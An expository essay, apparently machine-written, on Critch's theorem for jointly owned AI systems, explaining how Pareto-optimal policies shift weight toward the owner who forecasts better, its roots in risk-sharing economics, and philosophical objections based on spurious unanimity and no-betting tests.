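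Unequal starting weights can bring back part of the bet. If Alice starts with 0.6, a red cake raises her weight to about 0.69, so the robot gives her all of it. A green cake makes the two weights equal, and the robot halves it. Alice expects 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26 from this policy, and Bob expects 0.6 × 20 = 12. A robot that ignored the colour could also give Alice an expected 26, by giving her the whole cake 60 per cent of the time and halving it otherwise, but Bob would then expect only 8. Bob expects more when the robot uses the colour because it then gives Alice the whole cake in the case he considers less likely.

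### Why owners would choose it

Critch derives the shift of weight from the requirement that no other policy be better for both owners by their own forecasts. He doesn't assume that an AI should care more about what the better forecaster wants. Two states negotiating a treaty might still object to the shift, even if they accept that the AI should trust the better forecaster's predictions more. But if they insist on fixed weights where the theorem requires shifting ones, they may be turning down a policy that both of them prefer.

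Each state also expects its weight to rise under the arrangement. At the dam, A's weight will be 0.64 after a wet spring and 0.33 after a dry one. A puts the chance of a wet spring at 0.7, so it expects an average weight of 0.7 × 0.64 + 0.3 × 0.33, or about 0.55, up from 0.5 at the start. By B's forecast, B's weight will also average about 0.55. The two forecasts can't both be right, but they give each state a reason to sign before the AI starts.

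Efficient terms also make a deal less likely to collapse, as Critch had argued about the two nations. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), he added that a mediator can treat the value of each party's alternative to a deal as uncertain. In the cake example, the bet secures a deal that would otherwise fail whenever Alice's and Bob's alternatives are worth between 20 and 27, even if the mediator doesn't know the exact figure. Critch offered this as a reason people might choose such a policy, but told Filan that he does not regard the theorem as a recommendation.

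Critch and Russell expect ordinary contracts to work in a similar way. When parties with different beliefs look for terms that suit them both, the contract will tend to settle bets between them, even if nobody describes it that way. For example, a river treaty might give priority to irrigation after a dry spring and to electricity after a wet one. This would be a bet if the state that wants irrigation thought a dry spring more likely and the state that wants electricity thought a wet one more likely. Critch and Russell suggest that negotiators who recognised such bets might be able to design more attractive agreements.

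Owners can still gain by misreporting their forecasts, although an anonymous reviewer of Desai and colleagues' paper for the 2018 NIPS conference thought that the method "eliminates the problem of cheating". The reviewer reasoned that owners have an interest in supplying a good model because the AI favours the owner whose model explains the observations. In the cake example, suppose Alice is 90 per cent sure of red but tells the robot that she thinks red and green equally likely, while Bob honestly reports a 10 per cent chance of red. With equal starting weights, the robot still gives Alice all of a red cake, because her reported 50 per cent is well above Bob's 10. But it now halves a green cake, because her reported forecast did not do badly enough for her to lose everything. By her real forecast she expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, compared with 27 if she is honest. Bob expects 18, which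 is less than he would get from an even split. Critch had listed honest reporting among the problems that his framework still needed to solve.

### Facts as evidence about values

Desai and colleagues note that the AI's belief about the hidden coin in the imaginary problem is also its belief about which utility function is "correct". Strangely, this makes its observations evidence about which function is correct. If state A wants electricity and state B wants irrigation, a wet spring would count as evidence that electricity is the right thing to pursue.

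Critch finds this interpretation unnatural. The imaginary coin ties a claim about how the world works to a claim about what ought to be done, and he acknowledges that people often regard mixing the two as a basic error. He still thinks the interpretation may describe something about human beings. Many people feel that moral questions have right answers that they can find by observing the world. Suppose a person's mind is a mixture of several outlooks, each with its own beliefs and aims, and the person acts in a roughly Pareto-optimal way for all of them. When one outlook predicts events well and gains influence, the person might feel that they have discovered a moral truth.

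This is speculation, and Critch offers no evidence for it. Two states can use the theorem without accepting any of it, since an AI that kept a record of shifting weights would act exactly like one that was unsure which values were correct. The difference matters more for what the states can fairly say to each other afterwards. If one state's aims lose weight because the spring was dry, that state has lost a bet about the weather, and its neighbour has no grounds for claiming that those aims were less worthy.

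### Earlier work on sharing risk

Economists had already found much of this mathematics while studying how people share risks. In *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market*, Borch (1962) considered insurance companies that trade parts of their risks. He found that if each company does the best it can at the going price, the market will not in general reach a Pareto-optimal state, and that the companies have to negotiate to reach one.

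Robert Wilson's *The Theory of Syndicates* (1968) studies a case closer to that of a joint AI. His syndicate is a group that must make a common decision under uncertainty and then share the proceeds. Its members may differ in how much risk they tolerate and in the probabilities they assign. Wilson asked when such a group, if it shares risk in a Pareto-optimal way, behaves like a single person with one utility function and one set of probabilities.

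Amershi and Stoeckenius (1981) work through an example of this sharing in *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited*. An efficient contract divides the money so that, in every outcome, an extra dollar would add the same amount to the weighted sum of the members' expected utilities whoever received it. Each member's gain from that dollar counts in proportion to the probability they gave the outcome. If two members with equal weights both have logarithmic utility (a common model of someone who values each extra dollar less the more they have), they divide the money in proportion to those probabilities. A member who thought an outcome twice as likely as the other did gets two thirds of the money when it happens.

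This also shows that the robot refused to bet at 60/40 only because it had just three options. If it could cut the cake anywhere, and Alice and Bob had logarithmic utility, it would give Alice 60 per cent of a red cake and Bob 60 per cent of a green one. In general, if utilities rise smoothly and the owners can divide the stakes finely, even a slight disagreement leads to a small bet.

The two members with logarithmic utility behave, as a group, like one person whose probabilities are the average of theirs. But if one of them instead has a utility equal to the square root of the money, no single set of probabilities will describe the group's choices. A group with different beliefs acts like one person if each member's share in every outcome is a linear function of the total. Wilson concluded that this condition is also necessary, but Amershi and Stoeckenius gave a counterexample with a group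 of three. The published version of their paper, *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (1983), proved that linear shares are necessary only if it must be possible to build the group up from smaller syndicates in any order.

Critch's construction is consistent with this, even though it turns any pair of owners into a single agent, because that agent's utility depends on the hidden coin, which is not a fact about the world. Wilson was looking for a group utility that depends only on the money and group probabilities that depend only on events, and efficient groups often have neither.

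Gollier (2003), in *Who should we believe?*, examined whose beliefs count most in such a group. He divides the problem into two stages. In the one he too calls "cake-sharing", the group decides how to divide what it has in each possible event. It chooses the division that maximizes the sum of its members' utilities, each multiplied by that member's weight and by the probability that the member gave to the event. The same product of weight and probability appears in Critch's theorem. Gollier found that members who tolerate more risk have more influence on the group's probability for an event. If a member who bears 30 per cent of the group's risk raises her probability for an event by 1 per cent, the group should act as though its own probability had risen by 0.3 per cent. A member whom the others have fully insured has no influence, because she bears none of the risk.

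These models involve a single decision, but economists had also studied efficient sharing over time. Wilson (1967), in *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy*, derived a sequential policy for a syndicate in a simple special case. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, came much closer to the later theorem. They studied traders with different beliefs about an endless series of random events. In any Pareto-optimal allocation, what a trader consumes at a given date depends on a fixed welfare weight multiplied by the probability the trader gave to the whole history up to that date, adjusted for the trader's patience. If the traders are equally patient and have logarithmic utility, their shares of total wealth change exactly as probabilities do under Bayes' rule. Suppose one trader gives an event a 70 per cent chance, another gives it 40 per cent, and they start with equal wealth. If the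 event happens, the first will hold about 64 per cent of their combined wealth, the same as state A's weight after a wet spring.

*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) showed that beliefs and patience alone determine which traders survive in the long run in any Pareto-optimal allocation. *Diverse Beliefs* (2010) extends the analysis to continuous time without restricting the traders' beliefs, and recovers the familiar result for a market when those beliefs agree.

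Desai and colleagues cite none of this work. Critch described the theorem to Filan as "just linear algebra". When Filan asked why nobody had proved it before 2017, Critch guessed that researchers who study sequences of decisions and those who study disagreement had not combined their subjects. Two of the NIPS reviewers also considered the work new. It does seem new as a claim about planning by machines, but economists who study markets already had the central idea that efficient sharing between people with different beliefs rewards whoever predicted better, and continues to do so over time.

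The AI papers added a much wider range of decisions. Borch's companies and Blume and Easley's traders divide money or goods that each then enjoys alone, and their actions don't change which events occur. A joint AI's actions affect what happens next, and a single action can affect all its owners at once. For example, a dam's gates are open or shut for both states, and the states may not exchange any money that could pay the winner of a bet. Critch's theorem covers these cases because its probabilities depend on the AI's actions and its utilities can depend on anything that happens. Under the theorem, the winner of the bet gains influence over the AI's later choices rather than money.

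Engineers can also use the hidden coin to compute such policies, since any method that solves a single POMDP will also solve the problem for several owners. Desai and colleagues used an existing planning algorithm to build a small working example in which an agent crosses a grid on behalf of two owners. The NIPS reviewer who thought the method would prevent cheating objected to the term "reinforcement learning" because the agent has both owners' models from the start and only has to plan, whereas in reinforcement learning a machine improves its behaviour through trial and error.

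## How far and how fast influence moves

One wet spring raises state A's weight from 0.5 to 0.64, which still leaves both states with substantial influence over how the AI runs the dam. But the AI applies the same rule after every observation, so over time an owner whose forecast is only slightly worse than the other's can lose almost all its influence.

### The rate of the shift

After each observation, the AI multiplies the ratio of A's weight to B's by the probability A gave the observation and divides it by the probability B gave it. Suppose the AI repeatedly checks whether some event has happened, and each time A gives it a 60 per cent chance and B gives it 50 per cent. The AI multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 when the event happens and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 when it doesn't.

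Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into additions. The natural logarithm of the ratio rises by 0.182 when the event happens and falls by 0.223 when it doesn't. If the true rate is 60 per cent, the average change is 0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223, or about 0.020 per observation in A's favour. If the states start with equal weights, the logarithm starts at zero. At this average rate, it takes about 230 observations to reach 4.6, which corresponds to a ratio of about 99 to 1. A system that screened two countries' networks for attacks could collect that many in a day.

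The general formula uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a forecast is from the truth. If an event has true probability p and a forecast gives it q, the divergence is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Divergence is zero when a forecast is correct and grows as the forecast gets worse. The average change in the logarithm of the ratio of A's weight to B's equals B's divergence minus A's. QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets* derives this for traders who share a good efficiently, with repeated random draws from the same distribution.

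The table gives the drift when the true rate is 60 per cent and A's forecast is correct.

| B's forecast | Average drift per observation | Observations from equal weights to 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.192 | about 24 |
| 50% | 0.020 | about 230 |
| 55% | 0.005 | about 900 |
| 59% | 0.0002 | about 22,000 |

An error of one percentage point takes about a hundred times as long as an error of ten points to shift influence by the same amount.

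An owner can gain influence with inaccurate forecasts, as long as the other owner's are worse. At the dam, if half of all springs are wet, A's forecast of 70 per cent and B's of 40 per cent are both wrong, but B's is closer. The weights therefore drift towards B by about 0.067 a year and would take about 70 years to reach 99 to 1. The drift is slow only because there is one spring a year.

Frequent readings don't always shift the owners' weights faster, because the AI adjusts each owner's weight by the probability that owner gave the new observation in light of all the earlier ones. If a gauge reports the water level every minute, both states can predict the next reading from the last one, so thousands of readings might hardly change the weights.

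### Luck and early leads

The drift is an average, and luck can outweigh it for a long time. In the 60 and 50 per cent example, B still has about a 6 per cent chance of being ahead after 230 observations.

Luck matters more at the start, because the AI's choices can change well before the ratio reaches 99 to 1. In the earlier example with a compromise worth 7 to each state, the AI stops compromising once either state's weight passes 0.7. At the average drift, A's weight reaches 0.7 after about 42 observations. But there is more than a one-in-four chance that B's weight gets there first, since a short run in which the event happens less often than usual is enough. The AI would then serve B alone for a while, even though B's forecast is wrong.

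If B were right that the event happens half the time, the drift would favour B at almost the same rate, and B would lead by 99 to 1 after about 225 observations. Each state can therefore sign the agreement expecting to gain almost complete control in about the same time.

If two forecasts are equally inaccurate, the weights don't drift towards either party, but they still move far from the middle. QuantEcon simulates two traders whose beliefs are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions. After 100 periods, one trader or the other had more than 95 per cent of the goods in 79 per cent of the runs, and after 2,000 periods in 96 per cent. Each trader's share keeps swinging between almost nothing and almost everything, so no lead is permanent. Two states with equally poor forecasts could likewise take turns controlling their AI, and one of them could have almost no influence for long periods.

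### Every observation counts

An observation can shift the weights even if neither owner cares about it, as the colour of the cake did for Alice and Bob. Critch describes the policy as settling a bet on the machine's input at every step, until no remaining bet it could settle would appeal to both owners. If the dam's cameras also record passing boats, the state that predicts boat traffic better will gain influence over irrigation.

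Routine data can therefore outweigh rare events that matter far more. If A gave a disastrous flood ten times the probability that B did, and the flood happens, the ratio of A's weight to B's grows tenfold. But if B is better at predicting some routine signal by the one-point margin in the last row of the table, about 11,000 observations of that signal would cancel A's gain. The formula doesn't consider which prediction was more impressive, even though the two states might well agree that it was foreseeing the flood.

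An owner can also lose all its influence at once if it gave zero probability to something that then happens. The AI multiplies that owner's weight by zero, and no later accurate predictions can restore it. A very small probability is almost as damaging. If A and B start with equal weights, and A gives an event one chance in a hundred while B gives it one in a million, a single occurrence shifts the weights to 10,000 to 1 in A's favor.

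### Owners whose forecasts allow for learning

So far, each nation has been certain of its own figure and never revised it. A nation can instead spread its probability over several figures and learn from the data which is correct. Critch's model allows for this, because an unknown rate can be part of the hidden state of the world.

Suppose A and B both think the true rate is either 60 or 50 per cent. A gives the first possibility a 70 per cent chance and B gives it 30 per cent. If the rate is 60 per cent, both states will come to believe it, their predictions will agree, and the weights will stop moving. If they started with equal weights, A will end up with 0.7 and B with 0.3. QuantEcon finds this pattern in its simulations, where traders who give the truth some probability from the start always keep a share.

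Considering more possibilities can leave a trader with a smaller share. In another of these simulations, one trader divides its belief equally between two models and the other divides it among three. If one of the two models they have in common is correct, the first trader ends up with 60 per cent, because it gave that model a probability of one half instead of one third.

A trader who refuses to consider alternatives can lose far more. QuantEcon also compares a trader who is completely certain of a false model, and so never changes its mind, with one who is 99 per cent certain of it. The second trader's share eventually approaches 100 per cent. This trader takes about 18 periods to give the truth even odds if the truth is very different from the false model, and about 490 if the two are hard to tell apart.

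Giving the alternatives a tiny probability offers little protection, however. If the stubborn trader had given each alternative a probability of one in ten billion, it would have kept a share of about one part in fifty million. To keep real influence, a state would have to give every serious alternative to its own view a substantial probability before the AI started.

### The frozen lake experiment

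In 2018, Desai and colleagues observed the weight shift in a small version of FrozenLake, a simple grid game in which an agent moves north, south, east or west. Their version had two kinds of goal. Owner 1 wanted the agent to reach a goal marked 1 and believed that every move would work as intended. Owner 2 wanted it to reach a goal marked 2 and believed that the ice was slippery, so that 20 per cent of moves would take the agent to a neighbouring square it had not chosen.

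The agent could always see where it was. It didn't know which owner's model was correct, but each move gave it evidence. A successful move had probability 1 under owner 1's model and 0.8 under owner 2's, so it multiplied the ratio of owner 1's weight to owner 2's by 1.25. A failed move had probability zero under owner 1's model.

In the first run, every move worked. The agent set off towards goal 2 in the top right corner, but by frame 9 eight successful moves had multiplied the ratio by about six, and it turned downwards and went to goal 1. In the second run, the ice was slippery and the first move failed. Owner 1's weight immediately fell to zero, and the agent went to goal 2.

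The researchers also estimated how much reward the losing owner would expect at each step, since an owner who expects little more from the agent may be tempted to end the cooperation. At each step they ran 100 simulations of the rest of the journey, using the losing owner's own model, and averaged the rewards. In the first run, owner 2 thought it had a good chance until frame 9, after which its expected reward fell sharply. In the second, owner 1 could tell after one move that the agent would never reach owner 1's goal.

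Owner 2's confidence made sense given what it believed. It forecast that each new move had a one-in-five chance of failing, and a single failure would have given it all the weight. A state that is losing influence may likewise see little reason to worry, because the forecast that is reducing its influence also implies a recovery.

The experiment confirms that an ordinary planning method can produce the behaviour the theorem describes. It provides little evidence about how quickly real states would gain or lose influence, because both owners had simple models that never changed, and in each run one model was exactly right. Real states would probably have complicated models that were all partly wrong. In 2020 Critch told Filan that individual researchers had taken an interest in the framework, but that there had been no flurry of follow-up work.

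### What happens to poor forecasters in markets

In the early 1950s, Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman suggested that market competition would take wealth away from people with unrealistic beliefs. Sandroni's *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000) showed that this holds among traders who are equally patient and choose how much to save. Traders who predict accurately prosper, and the rest are driven out of the market.

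Blume and Easley's finding about long-run survival extends this to any Pareto-optimal allocation, and so to complete markets, in which people can trade on every possible event. Blume and Easley (2007) explain why in *Market Competition and Selection*, using two traders who disagree about the odds of an event that repeats forever. Each trader believes that almost none of the endless sequences the other expects can occur, so each would happily give up everything it owns in those sequences in return for more in the ones it expects. If one trader's odds are correct, the other has sold everything it would have had in the sequence that occurs. The trader with the wrong odds can't survive by being cautious, because attitudes to risk don't affect who survives in these economies.

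Incomplete markets, where some trades are impossible, can produce the opposite result. In one of Blume and Easley's cases, some traders are too optimistic about an asset and push up its price. Traders with accurate beliefs then sensibly spend more now and save so little that they eventually disappear.

A joint AI with a Pareto-optimal policy resembles a complete market, since it settles every bet its owners find mutually attractive. The owners could make it less complete, for instance by agreeing that no state's weight may fall below 0.2. This would generally give up some efficiency as they judge it in advance. Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) argue in *A Case for Incomplete Markets* that similar limits on financial trading, such as borrowing limits, can leave people better off when their beliefs differ. They also prove that if everyone is equally patient and starts with some share, an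 allocation that is efficient by the true probabilities never lets anyone's consumption dwindle to nothing, which implies that disagreement, rather than efficiency itself, ruins poor forecasters.

The market results depend on how people value consumption over time. *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences* (Borovička, 2013) studies traders whose attitude to risk is separate from their willingness to move consumption between dates. Some of these traders survived with incorrect beliefs, and in some cases the less accurate trader came to dominate. Critch's theorem doesn't cover such preferences, because it assumes each owner maximizes expected utility.

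### Unequal patience

Influence can also shift between owners who agree about every probability, if one of them is more patient. A yearly discount factor of 0.97 means that a benefit next year counts 97 per cent as much as the same benefit now. Suppose state A has a factor of 0.97 and state B has 0.95, and the AI maximizes a fixed weighted sum of the two states' total discounted benefits. Although the weights in that sum never change, after t years the AI's weight on the benefits A receives that year, relative to B's, has grown by a factor of (0.97/0.95)ᵗ, which is about 2.8 after 50 years.

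This part of the shift is predictable. B cares less about the distant future, so it trades later influence for more of what it wants early on. A treaty that permanently fixed the balance of current benefits would prevent this trade, even though the trade could make both states better off.

Patience and forecasting combine in a simple way. In year t, the ratio of the weights on current benefits is

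(w₁/w₂) × (δ₁/δ₂)ᵗ × (P₁/P₂),

where w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, δ₁ and δ₂ are the discount factors, and P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two forecasts gave to everything the AI has observed. Blume and colleagues use the equivalent condition for dividing goods. A patient owner can therefore make up for a poor forecast. In one of QuantEcon's examples, the trader with better beliefs still loses everything if its discount factor is less than about 0.81 times the other's.

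For a joint AI, patience would usually matter much less than forecasting. The difference between discount factors of 0.97 and 0.95 moves the logarithm of the ratio by about 0.021 a year, while the difference between a correct forecast of 60 per cent and an incorrect one of 50 per cent moves it by 0.020 per observation. With one observation a year, the two effects would almost cancel out if the more patient state were the worse forecaster. With hundreds of observations a day, the better forecaster would have nearly all the weight within days, while patience would take decades to make a noticeable difference.

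Different discount factors also make it risky to go back to the original weights at every step. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates this with an agent that values both work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, and its value halves with each day's delay. A day of work is worth 0.3 and loses only a tenth of its value with each day's delay. Adding up the totals gives these scores:

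| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for one day and then work. But if the agent adds up the values again the next day, it faces the same choice, so it plays again and plans to start work tomorrow. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans. Two states could have the same problem if their AI went back to the original weights every year. It might always serve the impatient state now and plan to start the patient state's long-term projects next year.

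Pitis proves that this problem is general. The proof combines Harsanyi's conditions with the requirement that the agent's preferences today about tomorrow's actions match the preferences it will have tomorrow. A rule that values each action only by the current situation can meet all these requirements only if the group has the same discount factor as every owner, which is impossible when the owners' factors differ. The agent therefore has to remember something about the past, and Pitis shows that one extra parameter for each objective is enough. For a joint AI, these parameters could track how far each owner's weight on current benefits had moved.

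The proof assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Pitis notes that the bargain in Desai and colleagues' framework is socially suboptimal when the AI has better information than its owners, and suggests trying to bring the owners' probabilities closer together.

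## Whether agreement built on contradictory forecasts counts

Negotiable reinforcement learning gets its authority from the owners' consent. Several economists and philosophers deny that consent based on contradictory forecasts gives a group a good reason to act. Anyone who accepts this objection will probably prefer an AI that keeps the weights on the owners' aims fixed and uses one forecast for everybody.

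### Agreement for opposite reasons

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) describes a poor country considering a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. One group of citizens wants to modernise and expects the bridge to let in so many foreign goods, people and techniques that the old way of life will disappear within a generation. The other citizens love the old way of life and expect the bridge to add only a little convenience. Both groups therefore want the bridge, and an international organisation will build it as soon as they agree. Mongin calls their agreement spurious unanimity and holds that it gives the organisation no reason to go ahead.

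In his argument, an observer has to judge what is best for the group, and she needs reasons for her judgement. People's preference for something is not a reason by itself, since they may not have thought about its effects. She can't bring in reasons of her own either, because the Pareto principle is supposed to derive the group's judgement from its members. That leaves the members' reasons, and when these contradict each other she can't accept them all. If she favours the bridge because she thinks the modernisers are right about its effects, she is relying on their forecast, and the support of the traditionalists adds nothing. This leaves open whether the bridge is a good idea.

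Such agreements don't require anyone to be irrational, and they are easy to find. Suppose two people rank two outcomes in opposite orders and their probabilities differ at all. Mongin shows that, if events divide finely enough, there is always some event that one of them thinks more likely than not and the other less likely than not. Both will want a bet on it. An AI that reads thousands of sensors has many such events available.

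States could also agree on a procedure because of contradictory forecasts. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of a vote on an amendment. Supporters and opponents each believe that more than two thirds of voters are on their side, so both groups welcome a two-thirds rule. Two blocs of states that left their AI's course to a later vote might agree on a voting rule for the same reason, each expecting to win. Accepting the same range of forecasts doesn't prevent such agreement. In an example from *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, two politicians have a common set of possible beliefs and still reach a spurious consensus.

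Mongin takes the argument further than most economists would. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Cynics welcome the end of the old ways but would rather the poor stayed as they are, because they worry that the poor might otherwise demand a say in politics. Sentimentalists want the poor to be more comfortable but would mourn the old ways. If each group cares more about the effect it likes, everyone still supports the bridge, but Mongin thinks the observer should not simply defer to them.

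If agreement counted only when the parties had the same reasons for it, few treaties would count. One state may accept a dam for the electricity despite the shipping, while another accepts it for the shipping despite the power lines, and neither has misunderstood anything. Gilboa and colleagues limit the objection to beliefs because, in their view, tastes can't be wrong. That limit seems right for owner states too, since without it even a compromise between states with the same forecast would be suspect.

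### The duel

In their 2004 paper on beliefs and tastes, Gilboa and colleagues describe two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling it off at 0 and dying at −5. If each gives himself an 85 per cent chance of winning, he expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10, slightly better than no duel, so both want to fight. At even odds, each would expect 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −2.

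No other shared odds would make the duel worthwhile for both men, because each needs a better than five-in-six chance of winning and they can't both have that. Whatever the odds, their expected utilities add up to −4, because one will gain 1 and the other will lose 5. Gilboa and his co-authors argue only that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, not that society should stop it.

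A war, or a race to build powerful AI, can start in the same way. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that advanced AI systems with extreme enough preferences or expectations may consider a conflict worthwhile beforehand, even if it turns out to be costly for all of them. Two governments are in the duellists' position if each is 85 per cent sure of winning a race and would lose five times as much by coming second as it would gain by coming first.

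But a duel needs two willing parties, whereas a state can start a race or a war alone, and its rival may have to join in even if it expects to lose. States may also act more from fear of falling behind than from overconfidence, in which case they have not agreed to anything, even spuriously.

A bet over control of a joint AI is different again, because it need not destroy anything. Influence passes from the losing state to the winning one, and the AI works as well as before. If we count a unit of utility equally for each owner, the total may fall or rise, depending on how much the owners lose by sharing. The cake bet lowers Alice and Bob's total from 40 to 30, because half a cake is worth two thirds of a whole one to each of them. But if full service from the AI is worth 10 to a state and the poor compromise is worth only 4 to each, a winner-takes-all bet raises the total from 8 to 10.

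### The no-betting test

Ten years after the duel example, two of its authors and the economist Larry Samuelson published a test for telling such cases apart. Gilboa and colleagues call it no-betting Pareto dominance. A change from one arrangement to another passes if it meets two conditions:

1. Everyone whom the change affects prefers the new arrangement by their own forecast.
2. There is at least one forecast under which, if they all held it, they would all prefer the new arrangement.

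The shared forecast is hypothetical. Nobody has to believe it, and it need not lie between the forecasts that people actually hold.

A deal can pass even if the parties disagree strongly about its chance of success. Agnes has an idea for a company that will earn 10 million dollars if it succeeds and lose the initial 1 million if it fails. She gives it a 90 per cent chance but won't risk her own money. Barry, who runs a venture capital fund, gives it only a 30 per cent chance. He is willing to put up the million in return for half the profit, since his expected gain is 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8 million dollars. Both would want the deal whether they shared Agnes's forecast or Barry's. The same could be true when a state supplies computing power to a more optimistic partner's AI project in return for a share of the benefits.

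The cake bet fails the test because no single forecast would make both Alice and Bob prefer it to an even split. Let p be the probability of a red cake in a forecast they share. Alice prefers the bet only if 30p is more than 20, so p must be above two thirds. Bob prefers it only if 30(1 − p) is more than 20, so p must be below one third.

A pure bet only moves existing wealth between parties whose starting wealth does not depend on the event. Gilboa and colleagues prove that no single forecast could lead all the parties to prefer such a bet, as long as none of them enjoys risk for its own sake. To prefer it, each would have to expect to end up with more wealth on average. They can't all expect this under the same forecast, because the bet doesn't increase their total wealth.

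They also relate the test to weighted sums. A change meets the second condition if and only if, for every set of fixed weights on the parties, the new arrangement gives a higher weighted sum than the old one in at least one possible state of the world. The cake bet fails because, with weights of one half each, it scores 15 whatever the colour, while the even split scores 20.

Some bets over an AI pass, depending on what they would replace. Suppose states A and B can choose between the compromise, worth 4 to each, and an AI that serves A fully after a wet spring and B fully after a dry one. Being served fully is worth 10 to a state, and not being served is worth 0. A gives a wet spring a 70 per cent chance, so it expects 7 from the bet. B gives a dry spring a 60 per cent chance, so it expects 6. The bet passes because, if both thought the chances were even, each would still expect 5, which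 is more than the compromise gives. The same bet would fail if it replaced a coin toss for control, which is also worth 5 to each, because no shared forecast gives both states a better than even chance.

The test is also lenient, since a bet can pass because of a forecast that everyone rejects. Suppose Abigail and Bart have 2 units of income each and are considering a joint investment. Abigail is certain it will leave her with 3 and Bart with nothing, and Bart is certain of the reverse. Both rule out a third outcome, in which they would get 4 each. But if all three outcomes were equally likely, each would expect about 2.33, which is more than they have now, so the investment passes.

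Gilboa and colleagues defend this result by arguing that if one of the two must be wrong, both may be. They admit a difficulty: anyone could justify a bet by adding a far-fetched possibility in which it brings everybody eternal bliss. Negotiators over a very powerful AI might not have to invent such a possibility, because some forecasts for these systems already include something close to eternal bliss.

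Qu (2017), in *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance*, closes the gap by requiring the shared forecast to match the parties' own wherever they already agree. Abigail and Bart agree that they won't get 4 each, so the shared forecast must rule that out too, and the investment fails Qu's test. An outsider needs to know the parties' beliefs to apply this test, but needs only their utilities and the fact that they want the deal to apply the no-betting test. The no-betting test therefore has an advantage if owners can gain by misreporting their forecasts.

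### A stricter test

A bet that fails the no-betting test is not necessarily worse than no bet. Alice and Bob each prefer the cake bet by their own forecasts, so the even split does not dominate it either, and the test leaves the two unranked. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) goes further.

In one story, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson disagreed about what was inside a pillow. Stiglitz thought there was a 90 per cent chance that the filling was natural, and Wilson thought there was a 10 per cent chance. They bet 100 dollars on it, although they would have to cut the pillow open to settle the bet and the winner would have to pay 50 dollars to replace it. Each expected to gain 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = 35 dollars, but together they would lose 50 dollars whoever was right.

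Brunnermeier and colleagues propose judging an arrangement under every mixture of the parties' forecasts. The arrangement is worse than the alternative if its weighted total is lower under all of these mixtures, so nobody has to find out which forecast is correct. The table compares this test, using equal weights, with the no-betting test.

| Bet | What it would replace | No-betting test | Total under any shared forecast |
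|---|---|---|---|
| Duel | no duel | fails | −4 instead of 0 |
| Ann and Bill's oil bet | each keeps a dollar | fails | 2 dollars either way |
| Cake bet | even split | fails | 30 instead of 40 |
| Bet on a wet spring | compromise worth 4 to each | passes | 10 instead of 8 |

Another version of their test uses no fixed weights. An arrangement is inefficient if, under each mixture of the forecasts, some alternative would be better for one party and no worse for the others. The cake bet is inefficient in this sense too. By Alice's forecast, the bet gives her an expected 27 and Bob 3. A robot that ignored the colour could give them 28 and 4 by giving Alice the whole cake 80 per cent of the time and halving it otherwise. The bet is Pareto-optimal by Critch's definition only because he uses a different forecast for each owner.

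In some disputes, the total benefit depends on whose forecast is right. In a variation on the pillow story, Wilson thinks that the pillow probably contains poison and that getting rid of it would be worth 100 dollars. Cutting it open is worthwhile if his forecast is right and wasteful if Stiglitz's is, and Brunnermeier and colleagues advise the planner not to intervene. States that disagree about the dangers of an AI race could be in the same position. If one state expects a disaster and the other expects faster progress, there may be no answer that holds under both forecasts.

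This test also relies on a stronger assumption, that the planner knows somebody's beliefs are distorted, for instance by overconfidence. Brunnermeier and his co-authors designed it for that situation and accept that it is paternalistic. They set aside the case where people simply started from different priors, which matters most for a joint AI whose owners have already listened to each other's views.

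### How the states could reply

A government could answer that it has the right to bet. Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, asks whether society should ever stop two investors from trading if both know they are trading only because they disagree and the trade harms nobody else.

Mongin leaves room for this answer by separating the Pareto principle, which is about what people prefer, from democratic sovereignty, which is about what they decide. If voters unanimously elected a president for tactical reasons, she would be legitimate even if many of them had preferred someone else. He thinks spurious agreement is probably a problem for democratic decisions too, but that it doesn't call democratic sovereignty into question. On this view, a treaty that lets an AI settle bets would bind the states that signed it, but the fact that they all wanted it wouldn't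 prove it was a good treaty.

Duffie's question leaves out third parties, who are hard to ignore when states bet. A government stakes the future of all its citizens, including those who reject its forecast, and a powerful AI would also affect countries that have no share in it. Gilboa and colleagues find the case for restricting bets particularly strong when institutions manage other people's money, as pension funds do. A government that stakes its influence over a powerful AI has a similar responsibility.

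Neither test needs a correct forecast, so both still apply if the states also object that no outside authority has one. Gilboa and his co-authors say they know of no objective way to measure the probability that oil will cost more than 100 dollars next year, and they designed their test with that in mind.

It is harder to say who would apply the test. The states would have to impose it on themselves, and each would expect to lose by doing so. Alice would give up an expected 27 for a certain 20. She may accept that either she or Bob is wrong, but she thinks it is Bob, and under the theorem's assumptions she has already taken his opinion into account. She would need some other reason to give up the bet, such as a duty to people who don't share her forecast.

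A rule against bets may also be difficult to apply consistently. *Regulation based on differences in beliefs* sets out three requirements for a regulator:

- It should allow trades between people with identical beliefs.
- If it allows several unrelated trades of that kind, it should also allow them side by side.
- If it allows two unrelated trades side by side, it should allow either of them alone.

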